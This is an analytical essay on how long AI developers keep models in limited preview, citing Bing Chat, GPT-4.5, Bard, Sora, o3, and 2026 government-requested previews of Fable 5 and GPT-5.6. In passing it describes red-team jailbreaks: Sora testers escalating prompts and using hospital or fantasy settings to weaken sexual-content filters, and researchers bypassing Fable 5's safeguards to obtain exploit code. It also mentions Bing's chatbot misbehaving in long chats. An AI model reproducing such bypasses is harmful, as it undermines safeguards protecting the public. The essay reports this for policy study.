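Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, traced the problem to chats of 15 or more questions. In long chats, the model could mix up which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. On 17 February Microsoft limited the number of turns, each consisting of a question and its reply, then raised the limits over the following weeks.

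| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft limited the length of each chat because of the model's bad behaviour. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* explained that clearing the conversation after five turns would stop the model from getting confused. When Microsoft doubled the original limit in March, its executive Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023).

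Microsoft gave the same explanation for the daily limit, but it fits less well. When a user reached 50 turns over ten short chats, each chat had started afresh, so an eleventh would have been no more likely to go wrong than the first. A daily limit does stop heavy users from taking up a large share of the servers. It may also have discouraged people who spent hours trying to provoke the chatbot. Microsoft didn't say the daily limit was meant to save capacity, so that is an inference.

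By late March, server load affected the limits too. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wanted to control unexplained delays in the chatbot's responses before relaxing the limits in its other modes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft To Relax Bing Chat Limits On Balanced Mode Before Other Modes* (2023).

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its approach to responsible AI, described the waitlist as a safety measure because limiting the number of users let the company discover misuse and deal with it "before broader release". But the daily pace of admissions followed the load on the servers. On 27 February Michael Schechter, a Bing vice president, wrote that "our systems are holding up well" and that his team would therefore keep approving people, as quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft continues to approve "lots" of Bing waitlist requests* (2023).

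The end of the Bing waitlist is hard to date. BGR's *Microsoft's Bing GPT-4 Chatbot Is Now Available Without A Waitlist* reported that journalists who signed up in mid-March got access immediately. Microsoft replied that the waitlist still existed and that it was testing faster admission for some users. It formally ended the waitlist on 4 May, 86 days after the launch, and said that what it had learned in the preview allowed it to let in more people.

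Lack of capacity can't have been the only reason Microsoft kept the waitlist, because it ended the waitlist on 4 May while still short of chips and accepted slower service. Within days users were complaining about slow replies, and Parakhin apologised that "we are not adding GPUs fast enough", according to Neowin's *Microsoft admits it needs to add more GPUs for faster Bing Chat*. He was asking for more capacity again in August.

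### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model, on 27 February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it a research preview, but any developer on a paid API tier and anyone with a $200 Pro subscription could use it that day, so its preview interval was zero. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan and the Team plan for small businesses were to get it the following week, and large companies and universities the week after that.

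Altman wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that OpenAI had wanted to launch GPT-4.5 on the Pro plan and the cheaper Plus plan at the same time, but "we've been growing a lot and are out of ...". He said the company would add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and then open the model to Plus.

Altman named the condition for wider access in advance and gave a date for it, which is stronger evidence of a capacity motive than anything in the dispute over Mythos Preview. The explanation was also mildly embarrassing, though a chief executive may not mind saying that demand exceeds supply. The price was also consistent with a shortage. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of GPT-4. The input price was 30 times that of GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's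 *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*. OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep GPT-4.5 in the API, because the chips that served it could also help to build future models.

The order of release is hard to reconcile with a safety motive. OpenAI had run its safety tests before launch, and anyone who paid $200 or had a paid API account, including someone planning to misuse GPT-4.5, could use the model on the first day without vetting.

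On 4 March Altman described almost exactly the choice between a waitlist and a rate limit illustrated above. TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch* (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI could open GPT-4.5 to every Plus subscriber the next day, but only with "a very low rate limit". He preferred to let people in over a few days so that they could have long conversations with the model.

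On 5 March, OpenAI forecast that the rollout of GPT-4.5 to Plus subscribers would take one to three days, then announced about an hour later that it had finished, according to KOCPC (2025). Plus subscribers had waited six days in all and still got only a small allowance, so OpenAI had both delayed their access and limited their use.

### Whether a capacity queue gives time for safety

A slow rollout limits the damage a fault can do, whether or not the developer chose to go slowly. A developer that can admit only 10,000 people a week because it lacks chips has as much time to find and repair faults as one that sets the same limit on purpose.

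A preview limited by computing capacity can still expose faults before most users have access, as Bing Chat's did. Microsoft could not have served everyone in February 2023, but the users it admitted found a serious fault that its own staff had missed. The fault appeared in long, intricate chats, which Microsoft described in a later post as "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Microsoft limited the length of chats within ten days of the launch, before most people on the waitlist had used the chatbot.

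But nothing requires a developer to study what the first users do during the wait, and the release goes ahead when the chips arrive even if nobody has. In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI did not mention anything it had learned from developers in the previous 114 days, and its promise of GPT-4.5 to Plus subscribers depended on a delivery of hardware. The length of the wait also depends on chip supply. If OpenAI had received more chips in April 2023, developers might have had GPT-4 two months earlier with the same evidence about its safety.

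The API queue could not have protected the public much, because anyone could already use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. It mainly delayed automated uses that send many requests, such as running many fake accounts.

Microsoft had both time and a review process before it launched the new Bing, but made poor use of them. It had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and later listed GPT-4 among the models reviewed. But an investigation by *The New Yorker* found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Fortune also found signs that users in India had encountered the misbehaving chatbot months before Roose did. If so, Microsoft could have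 learned about the fault well before February. OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly in adding the model to Bing, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in IANS's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

A developer that is short of chips could still promise to review what each group of users did before it admits the next, and to stop admitting users if it finds more than a stated amount of misuse. This would hardly slow the release while the servers were full. Once new chips arrived, keeping the promise might mean leaving some of them idle.

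## Early announcements and the question of marketing: Bard, Sora and o3

When a developer announces a model that most people can't use yet, safety or capacity may explain why it is holding the model back, but they don't fully explain the announcement, which is often made for publicity. A company can wait for chips without telling anyone, and OpenAI recruited outside testers for GPT-4 without announcing the model.

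Google's chatbot Bard and two OpenAI products, the video generator Sora and the reasoning model o3, all reached the public months after their announcements. By then, the companies had changed the underlying models.

| Name | Announced | Opened to the public | Days | Model announced | Model opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 6 February 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 93 | A small version of LaMDA | PaLM 2 |
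| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 | Sora | Sora Turbo |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 | An early version of o3 | A different version of o3 |

### How an early announcement helps a company

A company that publishes a record test score gets the credit that day, even if it can't sell the model for months. A rival that reaches the same score in the meantime looks like a follower.

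An early announcement can also stop customers from signing with a competitor. Suppose a film studio can sign a one-year contract for a video generator worth $100 a week to it, or $5,200 over the year. A second company promises a better one, worth $120 a week. If the studio waits *w* weeks for it, it gets 120 × (52 − *w*) dollars of value in the same year, which is more than $5,200 only if *w* is below about 8.7. The studio should wait if it expects the new product within two months, and sign if it knows the product is ten months away. The second company therefore gains by being vague about the date.

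Limited access attracts attention too, as it did for DALL·E 2. The developer chooses the first users and can sometimes choose which of their results the public sees.

Companies seldom admit to timing announcements and releases for marketing, so the evidence is mostly indirect. A release date that coincides with a conference or follows a rival's move suggests that something other than test results determined the date, although a conference is also a convenient occasion to release a product that is ready. Rules about what preview participants may publish are informative, as is a large difference between the model a company demonstrated and the one it sold. An internal document about holding back a finished model for effect would be much better evidence.

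### Bard

ChatGPT's success set off a "code red" at Google because it threatened the company's dominance in search, according to Fortune (2023). Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release. In the announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey*, chief executive Sundar Pichai (2023) wrote that trusted testers would get Bard first and the public would follow "in the coming weeks".

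He said Google would combine testers' feedback with its own tests until Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness", but he didn't say how Google would measure that. Google was starting with a small version of its language model LaMDA because that version needed much less computing power and could serve more people.

On 21 March Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the United States and Britain. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Hsiao and Collins (2023) published one of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant, and wrote that Google had limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, as Microsoft had done with Bing. These are signs of real caution, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that Google was careful partly because it had more to lose. A badly behaved chatbot could damage its image and its advertising business. A wrong plant name could embarrass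 Google without harming anyone, so a company that runs a preview to protect its reputation may look for different faults than one that runs a preview to protect the public.

A shortage of chips doesn't explain Bard's waitlist very well. Willison (2023) wrote in *Google Bard is now live* that he and other people he had talked to got access within a few hours of signing up. They may not have been typical applicants, but a queue that moves this fast does little to save computing power, screen users or make a product seem exclusive. Google had already dealt with much of the capacity problem by choosing a small model.

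The order of the announcements doesn't settle whether Google was reacting to Microsoft or Microsoft to Google. Google announced Bard in February, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing, which looks like an attempt to get ahead of Microsoft. But Microsoft only announced its event after Google had published its post, according to The Star's *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI ‘Bard’ to early testers* (2023). Google might still have heard about the event privately, and the press had reported in January that Microsoft was working on adding ChatGPT to Bing.

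Google's own schedule is better evidence. After ChatGPT took off, Google reportedly gave its team 100 days to build a competitor, and Sissie Hsiao, who helped lead the work, recalled that the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast" (Quartz, summarising an article in Wired). Google seems to have announced Bard on 6 February with at least 32 of those days left, since the 100 days would have started no earlier than ChatGPT's release.

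The technology writer John Gruber (2023) first suggested that Google might be far ahead of OpenAI and keeping quiet about it. In an update to the same post, he complained that Google had announced a lot of AI "vaporware", meaning products a company advertises long before it can deliver them, if it ever does. He told Google to ship a real product or shut up. Google did ship one, opening the waitlist for Bard 43 days after the announcement, which is a fair reading of "the coming weeks".

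Google dropped Bard's waitlist on 10 May at I/O, its developer conference. Microsoft had ended Bing's waitlist six days earlier, and Tech.co's *Google Scraps Bard AI Waitlist, Following Microsoft’s Lead* presented the timing as a sign of fierce competition. Hsiao (2023), in *What’s ahead for Bard*, wrote that Google wanted feedback from more people and described several improvements, but she cited no safety finding that had allowed the wider release. The release covered more than 180 countries and territories. It left out the European Union, and Google didn't explain why, according to TNW's *Google releases Bard to the world* (2023).

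Hsiao also wrote that Google had "recently" moved Bard to PaLM 2, a far more capable model. The LaMDA version therefore never left its preview, and the 93-day interval applies to the Bard product rather than to a single model. If "recently" means a few weeks at most, the testers spent most of that time finding faults in a model that Google was about to replace. Some of their findings would still have been useful, for example in designing the filters and the website.

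### Sora

OpenAI showed Sora, which makes short videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024. It gave access to red teamers, who look for harmful uses, and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. OpenAI was unusually frank about publicity in *Sora*, the page that introduced the model. It said it was sharing the work early to give the public a sense of what AI abilities are "on the horizon" and to get feedback from outsiders.

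Axios' *OpenAI joins race to make videos from text prompts* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had no plans to release Sora broadly any time soon because it was still working on misinformation, hateful content, bias and labelling. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was trying to keep customers away from competitors, since a studio that heard it would have had little reason to wait for Sora.

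OpenAI had also promised specific safety measures in February, which meant outsiders could later check whether it took them. It planned to add C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin, and was building a tool to recognise Sora's videos. When it released the product in December, every video carried the metadata, and it had an internal search tool to help trace videos back to Sora (OpenAI's *Sora is here*, 2024).

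The testing also changed the product. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes red teamers in nine countries who tested more than 15,000 generated videos. They found, for instance, that setting a scene in a hospital or a fantasy world could weaken the filters for sexual content, and OpenAI added further safeguards. They also used the most worrying video from one attempt as the starting point for the next, which let them make forbidden material that a single request would not produce. OpenAI tightened its filters in response. At launch, it let only a small group of testers upload pictures of people, so one of the riskiest features stayed in a limited preview.

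Most of this work came late in the 298 days. Red teamers tested a version without the product's safeguards in early 2024, but the campaign OpenAI describes in detail began in September, more than six months after the announcement. The length of Sora's preview is therefore a poor measure of how long this testing took.

Computing power was also a problem. In October 2024 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's head of product, said that before releasing Sora the company still had to improve the model, get "safety/impersonation/other things right, and scale compute", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. The February version had reportedly needed more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. OpenAI called the December version "significantly faster", but demand still exceeded capacity. The company had closed sign-ups by 10 December and reopened them by the 16th, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s Sora*. If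 a product must accept new users to count as generally available, the wait was up to 305 days.

OpenAI withdrew Sora in April 2026. Altman later said it did so to free computing power for coding, according to Podcast Alpha's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026). That makes Weil's explanation easier to believe, though it doesn't prove that computing power determined the release date in 2024.

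### The artists' protest

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists with early access put up a web page that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues accused OpenAI of using them for "art washing", or making Sora look like a useful and welcome tool for artists. They wrote that about 300 people were testing it without pay for a company worth $150 billion, and that a few would win a screening of their films. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it.

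OpenAI cut off access for all the artists after about three hours. By then the public had made 217 videos (Elwes, 2024, *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*). A spokesperson replied that taking part was voluntary, that artists had no obligation to use the tool or give feedback, and that hundreds of them had helped the company choose features and safeguards (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*).

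Both accounts can be true. The system card reports more than 500,000 requests from over 300 early users, or roughly 1,700 each, and OpenAI used data from this period in its safety evaluations. But one of the main lessons OpenAI describes was about convenience. Artists found that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI let paying users download videos without it and kept only the hidden metadata. This made Sora more useful to professionals but made fakes harder for ordinary viewers to recognise.

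The approval rule is the best evidence for the artists' complaint. OpenAI could have had a safety reason for it, such as keeping convincing fakes from circulating before its labels were ready. The rule also let OpenAI keep Sora's failures out of public view while its successes circulated. If the company only wanted to find faults, it could have restricted only the videos and let the artists describe the faults in public.

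The protesters were not neutral, since they wanted payment and better terms, but they gave up their access by speaking out, which makes their account more credible than a competitor's. They could describe how OpenAI treated them, but the letter contains no evidence that Sora was ready for the public and that OpenAI was delaying it for effect.

OpenAI also gave Sora to people with large audiences. The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee wrote on launch day, in a post quoted by Neurohive, that he had been using it for about a week. Companies often give reviewers access to products shortly before a launch, and this practice can explain about a week of the preview.

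The model OpenAI released was Sora Turbo, which it described as a new version. It didn't say whether it had retrained the model or mainly made it faster. The February model's interval is 298 days if Turbo was a small update, but has no end date if Turbo was a retrained successor. The artists had probably been using Turbo already, because The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the developer Tibor Blaho examined the code behind the protest page and found that it likely ran the "turbo" variant. If so, some outsiders had Turbo at least 13 days before its release.

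### o3

OpenAI announced o3 on the last day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily product announcements before Christmas 2024. OpenAI's event page lists the item as a preview of o3 and a "call for safety researchers". The model was of a new type that works through a problem at length before answering. Willison noted in covering the announcement that OpenAI had released the first such models in September, and that Google and the Chinese developers Qwen and DeepSeek had since followed.

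The most striking result came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI models. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, presented the scores alongside Altman at the event. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of the puzzles within the contest's budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. By a later estimate, the second run cost around $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5.

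The o3 that customers got in April 2025 scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, but solving all seven would have raised its score only to 60%. The high setting failed too often to give a reliable result.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released model used less computing power per question, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much this had helped. The December result was genuine, but customers could never buy the system that achieved it. OpenAI got credit for the record almost four months before it released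 o3.

OpenAI said the preview was for safety research. Its *Early access for safety testing* invited outsiders to build new tests and demonstrate dangerous abilities under controlled conditions, and its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed them to use the models only for safety research. One would expect a preview held for safety to recruit such people, and they had little value as customers. A public call could also reach researchers OpenAI didn't know, which is hard to do through private recruitment.

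But the researchers couldn't try o3 on the day of the announcement. The smaller o3-mini came first, and OpenAI warned on the application form that o3 wouldn't be available for several weeks, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI closed applications on 10 January, after three weeks, and wrote that the programme did not replace its formal safety tests. The company would have needed to publish almost none of the benchmark scores to recruit these researchers.

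Altman's launch plans also conflicted with what he had said that week. He had told an interviewer that he would prefer a federal testing framework before OpenAI released new reasoning models, but then said o3-mini would launch around the end of January, with o3 to follow (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks*).

OpenAI improved o3's safeguards before the release. It reported that it had completely rebuilt its safety training data and trained a monitor that flagged about 99% of the conversations in which human testers sought dangerous biological information (OpenAI, 2025). In the launch post, OpenAI doesn't credit any of this to the researchers who applied in December.

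Limited computing capacity is a plausible reason for the wait, though OpenAI did not give it. The version that set the record was far too expensive to offer to ordinary subscribers. OpenAI was also short of chips in February 2025, when it delayed GPT-4.5 for Plus subscribers. By April it could release o3 to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers on the same day, with the same usage limits as the models o3 replaced. *OpenAI debuts new 'reasoning' models and coding agent* (Kahn, 2025) described the release as an attempt to show that OpenAI could stay at the front of the field, so competition was a reason to release o3 as well as to announce it.

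The 117 days run from the announcement of o3 in December to the sale of a different version in April. The December version has no general release date, so its interval between preview and release has no end date. The April version's interval is zero, unless the invited researchers had already received that version, in which case the public dates don't show how long they had it before release.

### Inferring the motive

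Publicity probably explains the timing of these announcements. Without public announcements, Google could still have used the same trusted testers, and OpenAI could still have hired the same red teamers and approached safety researchers directly. The case is strongest for o3, because OpenAI published a record score for a system that the researchers applying for access couldn't yet use. For Sora, OpenAI partly stated this motive itself.

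It is much harder to show that either company delayed a finished product to get attention. Sora in February lacked safeguards that OpenAI later built, and the December version of o3 was too costly to sell widely. Bard is the least clear case. By 21 March Google was admitting some people within hours, so it could perhaps have opened the chatbot to everyone in its first two countries that week. It may have waited another 50 days to install PaLM 2, to save the news for its conference, or for both reasons.

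The companies' choice of words doesn't settle whether a limited release is marketing. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* presents the "limited invitations" for Sora's successor as part of an iterative approach to safety. Invitations limit early harm, but they also make a product look exclusive, whatever the company intends.

The dates also don't show whether publicity made the waits longer or shorter. A company that has already received press coverage may feel less need to hurry, but the public is also waiting for what it promised. To separate these effects, outsiders would need to know what release date each company had planned before it decided to announce its model.

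## Previews requested by the US government

Google and OpenAI chose the release dates of Bard, Sora and o3 themselves. But in June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had switched off two models that customers were already using, in response to an order from the same administration.

A preview requested by a government ends when officials agree to wider access or stop objecting to it, so the developer only partly controls when it ends. The developer may still have to wait after it has finished its tests and installed enough chips.

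One way to recognise such a preview is to imagine that the officials withdrew their request. A preview held only for the government would end at once, while one held for safety, capacity or publicity would continue. In the formula for mixed motives, the request adds a term *G*, the loss the developer expects if it refuses, and the preview continues as long as

*R* + *K* + *M* + *G* > *B*.

*G* can be large even when no law obliges the developer to agree, because the government also buys AI services and controls exports.

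A government request for a preview does not prove that the preview protects the public, because officials can have mixed motives too. In April, for example, the White House reportedly opposed expanding Project Glasswing partly to protect its own use of Anthropic's model.

### Voluntary testing before June 2026

Governments were already testing models before release through the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026). By then, Anthropic had worked with the US government on such tests for nearly two years.

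Developers took part in the testing voluntarily and decided for themselves what to do about the results. Like other private testing, this testing did not add to the preview interval.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump's executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up a system for reviewing AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, shared the main responsibility. The order describes three steps before a wider release:

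1. The government measures a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. If the model reaches a certain threshold, the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, designates it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access to help protect critical infrastructure, among other purposes.

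Under the order, the government's 30 days come before release "to other trusted partners". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described them as coming before public release. The public could wait weeks longer than that description suggests, because the order puts no limit on the partner preview. A full government review followed by a 13-day partner preview, the length of GPT-5.6's, would take 43 days. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Politico reported that a draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, which would have brought the total to 103 days with the same partner preview.

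Only the partner stage would count towards the preview interval. A developer that gave officials a model for a month, skipped the partner stage, and opened the model to everyone on the day of the announcement would have a preview interval of zero. Officials could also get much less than a month, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum.

Trump's order rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, objected that the designation isn't voluntary. The NSA makes it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). The designation imposes no legal duty under the order, and Koopman agreed that a developer could still decline to provide access. However, the ban on licensing covers only the order's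 section on these reviews, so it doesn't limit the government's other powers, such as export controls.

A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for selecting partners. A bank or software company selected as a partner could get a better model weeks before its competitors without anyone having to explain why.

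### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used export controls to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees.

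Americans could still have used the models legally, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* also reported the withdrawal, and Forlini wrote that the government had "effectively" taken the models off the market.

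Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If so, the suspension did not remove this ability from public use. The nationality rule was also poorly suited to the problem, since an American could have used the same method.

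Nearly all the public detail about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the finding seem minor. The government's letter contained no specifics. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That result supports the company's case, but it also comes from Anthropic's own account.

Access to Mythos 5 began to return on 26 June, when the government approved a set of American organisations. The clearance came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

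| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not released |
| 12 June | Offline | Offline | Not released |
| 26 June | Offline | Selected US organisations | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Public | Selected organisations | Limited preview |
| 9 July | Public | Selected organisations | Public |

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for government research. It is unclear whether the classifier alone would have been enough to end the controls.

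Fable 5's preview interval is still zero despite the suspension. The suspension temporarily reversed general availability, so it is better recorded as a separate gap. Fable 5 was offline for about 19 of the first 30 days after its release.

Anthropic had already done the sort of testing that government reviews are meant to provide. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. This testing didn't prevent the dispute, partly because nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak set a standard that would stop almost all new releases if applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted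 a transparent process set out in law. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

A limited preview of Fable 5 might have exposed the bypass earlier. Glasswing partners had spent two months using Mythos Preview to look for software flaws, but they had little opportunity to find ways around the classifiers that Anthropic had built for the public version.

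### GPT-5.6's 13-day preview

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was offline. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios, the US government had never previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

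The preview began the next day. About 20 partners got access through the API and Codex to the three GPT-5.6 models, of which Sol was the most capable. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each partner individually. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) summarised a report in The Information that Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

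OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) is vaguer than Altman's memo about the government's role. It describes a group "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials the names. The memo is probably better evidence of how much control officials had, because it was for Altman's own staff and makes the company look less independent.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. No law required OpenAI to agree. But Anthropic's models had gone offline two weeks earlier, and most of its customers still couldn't use them. OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same outcome if it refused. It wrote that the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability".

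In the same announcement, OpenAI also wrote that it had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because the model was more capable and it was uncertain how people might use it. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release even without a government request, though its objection to the process suggests that it would at least have given more people access sooner.

OpenAI planned to use the preview for safety work. Before launch, it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks. Human testing was to continue during the preview. OpenAI also wanted to learn how often its safeguards blocked or delayed legitimate work, which ordinary customers can show better than people trying to break the model. But with only about 20 partners, it would have seen a narrow range of that work.

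OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Forlini reported that the government had worked closely with the company before the release. In June OpenAI had promised general availability only "in the coming weeks" and had named no test that the model or its safeguards had to pass.

### Whether the government should review models first

OpenAI objected to the process in its launch announcement, writing that such reviews should not become the "long-term default" because they keep the best tools from the people who need them, including developers, businesses and those defending computer systems. Project Glasswing had around 200 organisations by June, ten times as many as the GPT-5.6 preview, but still excluded most of the hospitals, banks and local utilities that criminals attack.

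The 13-day delay also took up almost a fifth of GPT-5.6's time as OpenAI's best model, since GPT-6 Astra arrived 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began. A fixed delay takes up a larger share of that time for a developer that releases models this often than for one that releases a model every year.

There is still a good case for a short review. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, OpenAI found Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release less than three months earlier. Sol generated only about a third as many tokens. Its other results were more reassuring, since it found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. But OpenAI ran those tests on a model it was selling. Government reviewers don't earn money from an early release, and they may know about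 attackers' methods or weaknesses in government networks that they can't share with a company.

A head start also gives defenders time to find and repair flaws. How much they can repair in 13 days depends on the arrangements made for the preview. Trump's order called for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing fixes, but the deadline for forming it was 2 July, six days after GPT-5.6's partners got access.

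These arguments support external review more strongly than they support letting officials choose the customers. The government could test a model and its safeguards for a fixed time and publish a summary of its findings, while the developer chose its own partners.

### The framework since August

The administration presented its finished framework to selected companies on 4 August and kept it private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the meetings didn't know its contents. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies that attended could not scan or photograph the document and were essentially relying on memory.

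Most of what is known comes from people who attended. *Scoop* (2026), another Axios story, reports their account that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During a 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version. Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, but it leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

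The framework excludes open models, although the case for checking a model before release is stronger when the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies that have little reason to submit them to the NSA, but that doesn't explain why American developers of open models should be exempt.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and argued that secret, voluntary rules can't regulate such important technology. Some companies worried that firms that hadn't been briefed wouldn't volunteer for a process they knew little about, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Critics also warned that Washington might be quietly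 deciding who gets a head start in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

Classifying the tests is easier to defend than keeping the rest of the process secret, because publishing the tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the length of a review, the rules for choosing partners or the appeal procedure. Publishing those would let smaller companies know what to expect without revealing how the NSA measures hacking ability.

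Developers have kept sharing models with the government. On 21 July, before officials had finished the framework, Google said it had given them its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. On 2 September, the day before GPT-6 Astra launched, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of the model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

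Astra's preview lasted one day and GPT-5.6's lasted 13, even though OpenAI rated Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 below that level. The most likely explanation is that officials did more of their review of Astra before it was announced. A full 30-day review ending on launch day would have begun on 4 August, the day companies saw the framework. If government reviews now usually happen in private, they can delay a model by weeks without lengthening its preview.

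The public may also learn less from the reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the administration carries out the June order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

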